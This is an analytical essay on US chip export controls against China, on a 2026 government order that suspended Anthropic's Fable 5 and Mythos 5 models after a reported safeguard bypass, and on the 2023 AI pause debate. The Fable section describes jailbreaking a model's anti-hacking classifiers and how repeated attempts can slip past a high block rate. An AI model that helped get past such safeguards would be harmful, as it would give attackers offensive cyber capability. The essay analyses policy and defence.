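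Beijing's response to the H200 is the best available test of whether the controls backfired, but it supports two readings. Washington offered a chip that Chinese companies wanted and no Chinese company could match for training, and Beijing held back most of the shipments. Officials considered making companies buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with each H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). In July 2026 they reportedly told companies that they could have limited quantities for training but should prefer Chinese chips for running models. One reading is that four years of controls taught Beijing not to depend on Nvidia, and that lifting them no longer reverses this. The other is that Beijing always wanted its own chip industry and would eventually have protected it from imports anyway. Under either reading, selling chips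 to China is unlikely to work well as a way to keep it dependent while its government refuses to rely on them.

Huawei's output of AI chips remains small. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that nearly 40% of the Ascend 910C chips coming off the production line worked, up from about 20% a year before. A low yield wastes much of a factory's capacity. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Chinese companies asked for many times that number of H200s and similar chips in the six months to May 2026. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, points out that Huawei's best chips also relied on wafers from the Taiwanese company TSMC, which the controls have since cut off apart from smuggling.

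80,000 Hours estimates that the United States now makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, counting chips that American companies design but have made abroad. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on several measures but still faced major bottlenecks. These include the controls on chipmaking tools and memory, which limit how many chips Huawei can supply. The ban on Nvidia's products increases demand for Huawei's chips, but so far the limit on supply seems to matter more.

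### DeepSeek and efficient training

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model close to the best American ones. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Many people concluded that the export controls had failed, and some thought they had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to become more efficient.

The alarm was over the cost of training V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which comes to about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. That figure covers only the final training run and leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the cost of the data centre. Nvidia, an American company, had designed the H800 to fit the 2022 limits, so DeepSeek's success showed a weakness in those limits more than an ability to manage without Nvidia.

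One of DeepSeek's techniques looks like a product of the controls. Because the H800 exchanged data slowly, DeepSeek's engineers reserved part of each chip for handling traffic with other chips and arranged the work so that calculation could continue in the meantime. They would have had less reason to do this with H100s. But V3's other efficiency techniques cut costs on any chip. For example, V3 uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, an approach American and French developers were already using. A company with little money would have wanted such savings with or without the controls.

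The controls would have backfired through efficiency only if Chinese developers gained more from these methods than they lost in chips. DeepSeek published its methods, so American developers could use them too. If China has 1 unit of computing power and the United States has 16, a method both countries use that triples the value of each unit gives them the equivalent of 3 and 48, which is the same ratio. Scarcity also may not make researchers more inventive. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites an argument by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that developers with more computing power should find improvements at least as fast, because they can run more experiments.

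One comparison does support the critics. Epoch AI's data include a rough estimate that xAI used 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out four months later and used about 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, or 120 times fewer. Grok 4 scored 147.4 on Epoch's Capabilities Index and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1, a difference within the margin of error. Moonshot had four more months of other people's discoveries to draw on, but the comparison shows that a limit on chips can be a poor predictor of the gap between two particular models.

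DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

### The spread of Chinese open-weight models

Most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, while the leading American ones generally don't. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) credits permissive licences, low prices and easy collaboration with spreading Chinese AI around the world. The controls may have encouraged Chinese developers to publish their weights, because a developer without enough chips to serve millions of customers can still win users if they run the model on their own machines.

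Chip shortages may have led Chinese developers to release open-weight models, but they don't seem to be the main reason. Meta had plenty of chips and published its Llama models from 2023 on. Alibaba began releasing open-weight models that same year, and a latecomer that cannot charge much for its product has good reason to give it away. Release policies also vary among companies under the same controls. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max, one of its strongest models of 2025, only through its own service.

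Wide use of Chinese models is at most a secondary drawback if the controls are meant to slow Chinese frontier development. It matters more to people worried about misuse, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. But blaming the controls for that risk would require evidence that Chinese developers would have kept their weights private if they had had more chips.

### How far behind Chinese models are

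Epoch AI and the British government's AI Security Institute have both measured how far Chinese models lag. Epoch calculates how long ago the best American model reached the best Chinese model's current score on its Capabilities Index. NDTV's *Chinese AI innovations like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max* reports the institute's comparison of Chinese open-weight models with closed ones. Just after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated the model's lag on two indexes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

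| Measured by | Period | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Most of 2025 | Chinese open-weight and frontier closed models | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2026 | The same | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Since January 2026 | Best open-weight models from any country and frontier closed models | 4 months on average |
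| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3, on Epoch's index (preliminary score) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3, on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

The last two rows concern the same model, so the choice of test can change the estimated gap by three or four months. Short coding problems and tasks for AI agents make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 was very good at coding. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematical problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 declared the gap "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). That figure is a difference in scores, and even a small one can take months to make up.

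Most of these measures probably understate the American lead. They count from release dates, but OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to account for this. The lag also looks longer when measured by how long China will take to reach today's frontier. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by scaling01's trend lines, a Chinese model would match it in March 2027.

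So the lag seems to have shrunk somewhat since 2025. This doesn't show that the controls failed, because the lag might have shrunk more without them. Epoch's series also begins in 2023, after the first rule, so it has no data from before the controls for comparison.

Estimates of computing power give a rough idea of how long the controls have delayed Chinese developers. American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese developers, even including what the Chinese developers rent abroad. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress calculates that this advantage should give American developers a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese developers close about half of that gap by distilling American models. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so on this estimate each doubling adds roughly three months to the lead. If Chinese developers would have had twice their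 present computing power without the controls, the controls have delayed them by about three months, or by about six and a half months if they would have had four times as much.

The controls don't account for all of the sixteenfold gap. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and Kyle Chan, an expert on Chinese technology, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese labs lack both chips and capital. But the large Chinese technology companies had the money to seek millions of H200s, so the controls probably account for at least a factor of two in the gap.

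Chinese developers describe a serious shortage of computing power. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule of November 2026 "sets everyone back in China". Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, says the shortage also makes it harder to recruit Chinese researchers from America, because they would be less free to try out ideas. These people may exaggerate, since they can use a shortage to excuse a late model or argue for import permits. But they have said much the same since 2024, and a shortage is unflattering for a company to admit to investors.

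### Who gains from which answer

Nvidia would gain from looser controls. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, argued that the controls had failed and that selling chips would keep Chinese programmers on American technology. He resigned in November 2026 amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that, after the November rule, the bank Jefferies estimated that Nvidia might lose $44 billion to $62 billion of revenue in the next year. Nvidia's interim chief executive said that it would lose nothing, because other customers were waiting. If she is right, Nvidia cares less about next year's sales than about preventing Huawei from becoming a worldwide competitor. Huang's argument could still be correct, since Nvidia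 would be among the first to notice if Chinese customers stopped needing it.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also pushed for more sales abroad. The New York Times found that he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while he was shaping policy, though he says ethics officials approved this. On the other side, Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs for customers, argues that limits on computing power keep those labs from catching up, and that those labs have stayed close through loopholes and distillation. The Institute for Progress, which produced many of the estimates used here, sells no chips or models, but it has argued publicly against selling advanced chips to China. SMIC and Huawei profit from the controls, so they have no reason to object to them strongly in public.

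### A slower rival now or leverage later

The evidence suggests that the controls have slowed Chinese frontier development by some months and have not backfired on that measure. It is harder to judge how they affect Washington's ability to slow Chinese developers again, or to bargain with Beijing, when models are more dangerous. That leverage depends on how much China still needs American chips.

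Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese output of AI computing power doubles each year relative to American output. Starting from a fiftyfold gap, China would match American output in about five and a half years, in 2032. If that would have taken until 2034 without the controls, the United States has gained some months of delay now but given up two years of leverage in the 2030s. People who expect the decisive advances in AI before 2030 should favor that trade, while people who expect them later may not. Much of the dispute about chips stems from this disagreement about timing.

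Saving export controls for later also has drawbacks. If the United States had sold chips freely until, say, 2028 and then banned sales, Chinese companies would have had far more chips in stock, and Beijing would have begun its drive for chip independence then instead. The United States would also not have slowed Chinese developers in the years before the ban. Waiting makes sense only if the later moment is much more important and the government can be trusted to recognise it.

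China has found its own leverage in rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic products. It restricted their export in October 2025, shortly after BIS had extended its controls to companies owned by blacklisted firms. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) reports that both governments then suspended their measures for a year. The Business Times describes a subsequent tacit understanding in which Washington held off on new technology limits and China kept exporting the minerals. According to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed for fear of a "blow up" with Beijing.

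This is the clearest sign that restricting chips has made it harder to restrict them further. But China had other reasons to use rare earths as leverage, above all the tariffs of 2025, and Washington issued the rule on rented chips anyway. China has promised countermeasures, and the truce on rare earths expires on 10 January 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*. If Washington withdraws the rule to get minerals, that would be stronger evidence that it has lost leverage.

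Several other developments would show that the long-term loss outweighs the delay:

- Chinese companies train models near the frontier entirely on Chinese chips with Chinese-made memory, and the lag doesn't grow.
- China's output of computing power, not just its number of chips, rises much faster than the American total. The share of Huawei's chips with Chinese memory should climb well above 16% first.
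- The premium for smuggled Nvidia chips disappears while demand for AI in China is still growing, because buyers have a good substitute.
- A new American restriction no longer moves the share prices or the release schedules of Chinese developers.

Even all four together would not prove that the controls were responsible, since China might have built the same industry anyway. Plans that Huawei, SMIC and the Chinese government wrote before October 2022 would help settle this if they set targets for AI chip output. If output far exceeded those targets after the controls, and the extra chips eventually gave Chinese developers more computing power than the controls had taken away, the policy would have backfired on the measure that matters most to its supporters.

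## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls, used export law to order Anthropic to keep two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, away from all foreign nationals. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and Fable 5 stayed off for almost three weeks. Critics say the order took a tool away from people who defend computer networks and pushed allies towards models that nobody can withdraw.

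### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was released to the general public with strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few vetted partners could use it, for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing.

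Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Although Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, it reported the finding to the government on the night of Thursday 11 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that night or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

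The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Willison (2026), a software developer who ran a script to detect the cutoff, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

Anthropic's engineers met officials in Washington the following Monday. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed offline. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July.

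### How an order about foreigners reached everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered, for example, a Canadian engineer in San Francisco.

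The order took effect at once and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check the nationality of its users, so it could comply only by cutting off Americans too. Even a nationality check at login would have missed some users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that companies build models into their own software, which may automatically pass on requests from foreign employees.

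The letter gave a much narrower reason. Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

| Group | Did the letter name them as a danger? | Did the order cover them? | Did they lose access? |
|---|---|---|---|
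| Military intelligence in China and Russia | Yes | Yes | Anthropic says it already blocked access from China |
| Users in allied countries | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | No | Yes | Yes; the 26 June letter exempted them for Mythos 5 |
| American users | No | No | Yes |

The third row matters for the pace of AI development because many of Anthropic's employees were born abroad and need its models for their work. A rule about who could use a product may therefore also have slowed the company's research for two weeks. Nobody has published an estimate of that slowdown, and the government never said it wanted to slow research.

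The legal basis was also new. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the letter relied on powers over emerging technologies and foreign military intelligence. The Commerce Department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 opinions that using software remotely, without receiving the code, is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none.

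The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein nevertheless called the order "facially plausible" in Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic*. One customer, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it. The government withdrew the order less than three weeks after issuing it, which left the courts little time to rule.

### Was the flaw serious enough?

The administration blamed Anthropic's response as much as the flaw. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote on 13 June that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Officials then issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). A senior official accused the company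 of "recklessness", according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

The order may have had another motive. A source told Semafor that the White House suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned this when they discussed Fable 5. Some people suspected that the order was revenge for the company's dispute with the Pentagon, but Sacks denied that it was.

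Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the government had described the evidence only verbally, and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. The company had let the government test Fable 5 before launch, and officials had raised no objection. Anthropic later tried to reproduce Amazon's results on other models, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, matched the most serious one.

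That comparison does not fully answer the officials' concern. Anthropic measured what Amazon's researchers had got out of Fable 5, while the government worried about what someone else might get, because the same safeguards restricted access to the abilities of Mythos. An official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they fell short of Mythos. On this view, a flaw in the safeguards matters more when the abilities they restrict are more dangerous.

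Anthropic's better reply is that its classifiers deliberately block a wide band of probably harmless requests around the dangerous ones, so someone can get past the outer edge and still be far from anything harmful. Anthropic believes that every bypass of Fable 5 reported by 30 June stayed near that edge, and that nobody had found a "universal" bypass, which would unlock a whole class of dangerous abilities.

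Security specialists mostly sided with the company. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the order. Early reports put the number of signatories at about 80, and Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) gives more than 100. According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, the signatories argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it.

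The flaw looks minor on the public evidence, but much of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which also gave Moussouris the report. Officials had less than a day to judge a warning about a model with exceptional hacking abilities. It would have been reasonable to ask Anthropic to withdraw a three-day-old product for a weekend while independent experts read the report, and Amodei might have avoided the order by agreeing. The order itself is harder to defend because it had no end date and covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had what the bypass was supposed to unlock.

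### What the government got

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model answers instead. The figure is Anthropic's own and covers one technique, so it does not measure how safe Fable 5 is in general. A high block rate can also mislead if people can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would get through at least once with probability

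1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 63%.

Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse, and it says the rare attempts that succeed don't produce enough detail to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests from programmers.

Anthropic would probably have been slower to make this change without the order, because it thought the behaviour was harmless and had spent Friday telling officials so. The order worked by Sacks's measure, which was whether the flaw was fixed, but it is less clear that the fix made anyone safer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's own testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, it found both sets extraordinarily strong, which would mean the old ones needed little repair.

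Anthropic also promised the government that it would look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). When a model advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic will give chosen agencies earlier access to the model and its safeguards, along with engineers and computing power to help test them. This extends an existing arrangement, under which Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years.

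The third result is a draft scale for rating bypasses, which Anthropic is writing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores each bypass on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it.

A shared scale would have been useful on 12 June, when the two sides were arguing about severity with no agreed way to measure it. But the first point has the same weakness as the clauses about competitors in company safety policies. A bypass scores low if other available models can do the same thing, so the same bypass scores lower as those models become more dangerous. The scale also leaves open who decides the score and what score should lead a government to act.

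### What defenders lost

Security teams use these models to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. Edgard Capdevielle, the chief executive of Nozomi Networks, told SC Media, "Restricting access to advanced AI does not reduce cyber risk". He argued that attackers would keep using whatever they already had while defenders obeyed the rules.

The open letter is in some tension with itself on this point. If Fable 5 was not uniquely good at finding flaws, defenders who lost it would have lost little, because they could switch to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were both still available. The complaint is stronger for Mythos 5. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said that only the Mythos models could turn such findings into complete automated attacks, which defenders can use to test their own systems. Project Glasswing's partners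 therefore lost a capability they could not replace, some for two weeks and others for longer. No public evidence links the gap to a successful attack. The loss was a side effect of the order, and the government could have avoided most of it by exempting the vetted partners.

The letter also warned that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. If so, even a permanent ban on Fable 5 would have delayed a foreign intelligence service by only months.

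### Calls for sovereignty in allied countries

Politicians in allied countries reacted more to how the model was shut down than to the loss of the model itself. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said that a nation that relies on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers, companies and hospitals were trying out. *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) reports alarm among Canadian leaders as well.

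The European Commission said emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, and that the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty. But it had proposed a package of laws on that subject earlier in June, and Canada had published a national AI strategy with similar aims shortly before the order. The shutdown therefore can't have caused either plan, although both became easier to defend after it.

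In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, researchers disagree about what Europe should do. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich calls for a joint European effort on models and chips, similar to the aircraft maker Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot build a competitor to Fable 5 and should secure access through contracts, backed by trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen doubts that Europe has enough data centres or electricity, and says Mistral has fallen far behind.

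Open-weight models offer partial protection against such an order, because a company that has downloaded one can keep running it whatever the US government decides. But Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned that nobody should count on companies to keep publishing them. If they stop, customers will be left with models that become outdated.

### Did customers leave?

The order might have weakened the control it was meant to exercise if many customers had moved to open-weight models, which no government can recall. There is little evidence that they did. After the restrictions ended, Andrew Bloster of the software security firm Black Duck described a "chilling effect" in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, saying that security leaders around the world were now wary of models a government could withdraw. This was his opinion, and he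 gave no figures for lost customers.

European companies seem to have stayed with their American AI suppliers, at least at first. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, written while Fable 5 was still offline, quotes several experts who say that businesses choose AI suppliers mainly on performance and price. The software company SAP argued that month that fully local infrastructure might be neither feasible nor desirable. Thales and Telefónica had both signed partnerships with Google Cloud in May, before the order. Those deals show how firmly European companies were tied to American suppliers, but not how they responded to the shutdown.

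Some large firms protect themselves by using several AI suppliers. Siemens uses the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen alongside American and European ones, and Renault works with Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek. Neither company is known to have done so because of the shutdown. Such firms can also keep using American models and hold the others in reserve. The US government then loses some leverage, but Anthropic may lose few sales.

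Fable 5 had also been available for only three days, and the easiest replacement was another Anthropic model. A better test would compare the change in European companies' use of open-weight models from May to the autumn with the trend before June. Without such figures, the claim that the order drove customers away is unproven.

### Who will report the next flaw?

Amazon's call also showed companies that a report to Washington can take another company's model off the market within about a day. That gives competitors more reason to look for flaws and exaggerate them, while customers who depend on a model have more reason to keep quiet or tell only the developer. Developers have more reason to answer reports quickly, but also to avoid creating records of minor flaws that an official might misread.

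Amazon had several of these interests, since it invested in Anthropic, supplied it and sold AI models itself. It would not discuss what it had told the government, so its motives are unknown.

Anthropic's first steps encouraged reporting. It opened a programme on HackerOne, a website where researchers submit security flaws, set up a team to monitor reports around the clock, and promised to tell the government about significant bypasses. ITPro reported that the company later withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British government's AI Security Institute, which had never before been left out of testing ahead of an Anthropic release. If Anthropic did so because it feared another export order, then the order led it to give up an experienced outside tester, but no public evidence establishes that motive. Figures on how many flaws outsiders report, and whether they tell the developer or the government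 first, would be better evidence of the order's effect than any single decision.

### The order and the federal vetting plan

After the order, the government could influence releases without a new law. A person familiar with the matter told Axios, "This is a de-facto licensing regime", and an official said any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. On 26 June another developer announced it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It called this a short-term step while it and the government worked out a repeatable process for later releases.

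The federal government would very likely have adopted some form of vetting for frontier models even if Amazon had found nothing. Its August 2026 vetting plan came within two months of the restoration, but it had begun working toward such reviews before the shutdown. On 2 June, ten days before the shutdown order, Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to share frontier models with the government voluntarily for a cybersecurity review. Anthropic says it had been working with officials on that approach since about the third week of April. The break-ins by AI agents that came to light over the summer gave officials a further reason for vetting.

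The shutdown more plausibly changed how voluntary the reviews were. A developer that declined one in early June risked little, but by July it had seen a competitor lose its best product overnight. This gave the government more power over releases, but that power is insecure because it relies on a reading of export law that no court has confirmed, and companies may resist a power they cannot predict. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that, until Congress acts, American developers can lose their flagship products with little notice. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with clear and public rules. Drafts of the review process from before 12 June would help settle how much the shutdown added, if they show whether officials already meant to hold back models that failed.

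## The 2023 call for a six-month pause and the overhang argument

In March 2023, researchers and business people signed an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful models for six months. They had no legal authority to require this, unlike the commerce secretary, who could take Fable 5 offline with one letter because he claimed the authority of export law. The leading developers carried on, but the letter led to a debate in which people who feared advanced AI argued that a pause would make it more dangerous.

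### What the signatories wanted

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, strict enough that any system following them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

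The letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, computer scientists who had advised on the text, signed it, as did Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, were among the early signatories (Fortune, 2023). Pranksters added the names of some people who had never agreed to sign.

The Future of Life Institute explained how it expected its letter to work in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It believed that the companies would like to pause but feared their competitors, and that a public promise by all of them would remove this pressure. It also expected the proposal to build political support for measures that would take longer than six months. It answered the objection that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that.

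### What developers did in the next six months

Google kept training a model of the kind the signatories wanted to stop. In May Google (2023) announced that its next model, Gemini, was "still in training". Epoch AI later estimated that training the largest version took 5.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, against 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-4. Both figures are rough, but Gemini probably took more than twice as much computation to train as GPT-4.

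OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4 that spring. In April, Sam Altman said it would not do so "for some time" and complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed (SiliconANGLE, 2023). At first, therefore, a pause would have hardly slowed OpenAI but would have stopped Google, which was behind. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, slowing only the follower lowers the risk, though nobody proposed the pause for that reason.

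Musk was meanwhile starting his own AI developer. *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023) describes the launch of xAI on 12 July with a team of twelve, most of whom had worked at Google or DeepMind. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the rival developer Inflection AI, said he looked "a little bit askance" at signing a call for a pause while speeding up one's own work. In September Amazon announced it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic.

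Gizmodo's *Remember that letter calling for a pause on AI* (2023) concluded that the pause had been "more like a firing gun", and the Future of Life Institute admitted that the race had, if anything, intensified. But neither offers evidence that the letter was the cause. Musk had founded his company on 9 March, 13 days before the date on the letter, according to a business filing cited in eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*. Google is unlikely to have planned and begun a training run of that size in the seven weeks between the letter and Google's announcement. Amazon needed an answer to Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI whether or not anyone called for a pause. The letter failed to slow development, but there is no good evidence that it backfired.

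### The effect on public debate

The letter did more for public debate. According to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), it helped make deep fears about AI respectable. In the following months, the White House obtained safety promises from the companies and the British government called a summit on frontier AI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, considered the letter a success for these reasons in The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter*. One signatory, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, said in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that he had signed to make experts' fears known. Another, the psychologist Gary Marcus, complained in the same piece that there had been much talk but no new laws.

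It is uncertain how much of this the letter caused. ChatGPT had been public for four months, and politicians would have had to respond to it anyway. The European Union had been working on its AI Act since 2021. The letter probably brought forward the part of the debate about catastrophe, because it gave journalists a simple demand backed by famous people. Hoffman thought it also did harm, because the signatories had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. "It hurts the cause", he told Axios. He had a competing company to run, which may have influenced his view, and the companies' promises to the White House suggest that any loss of goodwill did not prevent cooperation.

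### Why a pause might backfire

In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate about pausing AI. All the participants thought AI was dangerous. But according to Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023), the organisers could not find anyone to defend the plain six-month pause, even though several participants had signed the letter.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, gave the fullest case that a pause would backfire. One of her arguments was that an overhang of computing power would lead to a sudden leap in capability when the pause ended. She thinks most of the danger lies in sudden leaps. When each model is only slightly more capable than the last, researchers can find a fault, correct it and use the older, well-tested models to help check the new one. After a leap, they might get only one attempt.

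She also expected a pause to hurt safety research, because researchers would have to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already control fairly well. As evidence, she cited the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose system to study and produced theories that she considered mostly unproductive.

Her third point was that a pause could shift AI development to countries that did not join, since she did not believe every important country would. Companies in participating countries could secretly rent computers in the others, and the researchers who cared least about safety would be the most willing to move.

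Matthew Barnett, another participant, worried that nobody would be able to end a pause. Germany's three-month suspension of some nuclear plants in 2011 became part of a complete phase-out. Nobody knows how to prove that an advanced model is safe, so a government that demanded proof would keep extending the ban. This could easily happen under the institute's own standard, "beyond a reasonable doubt". The overhang would also grow during the ban, which would make officials even more afraid to lift it. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of restrictions with no fixed end date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Since training gets cheaper every year, he thought that only a worldwide police state could maintain such a ban for more than a few decades. He was undecided about a brief pause.

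These dangers cannot all be at their worst in the same pause. If work moves abroad and continues at nearly the old pace, people still see most of the intermediate models, and the leap at the end is small. The leap is large only if nearly everyone obeys the pause. A critic can reasonably call either result bad, but shouldn't add the full harm of one to the full harm of the other.

### Working out the overhang

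According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power used in the largest training runs for language models grows about fivefold a year. If growth is steady, the largest run after *t* years is 5<sup>*t*</sup> times the size of the largest run today. For half a year that is

5<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 2.2.

If developers stop training for six months but keep buying chips as planned, the first run afterwards can be 2.2 times as large as the last one before the halt. Epoch AI gives a likely range of fourfold to sixfold annual growth in run size, which puts the six-month increase at 2.0 to 2.4 times. The increase is smaller if run size can grow only as fast as the world's stock of AI chips. That stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so half a year at that rate allows a run 1.7 times as large.

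Without any pause, developers would also have started a run 2.2 times as large in month six. The halt therefore returns them to the old trend and does not push them above it. Afterwards, a company can use the chips it bought during the halt, but it cannot recover the computing time it lost while they stood idle.

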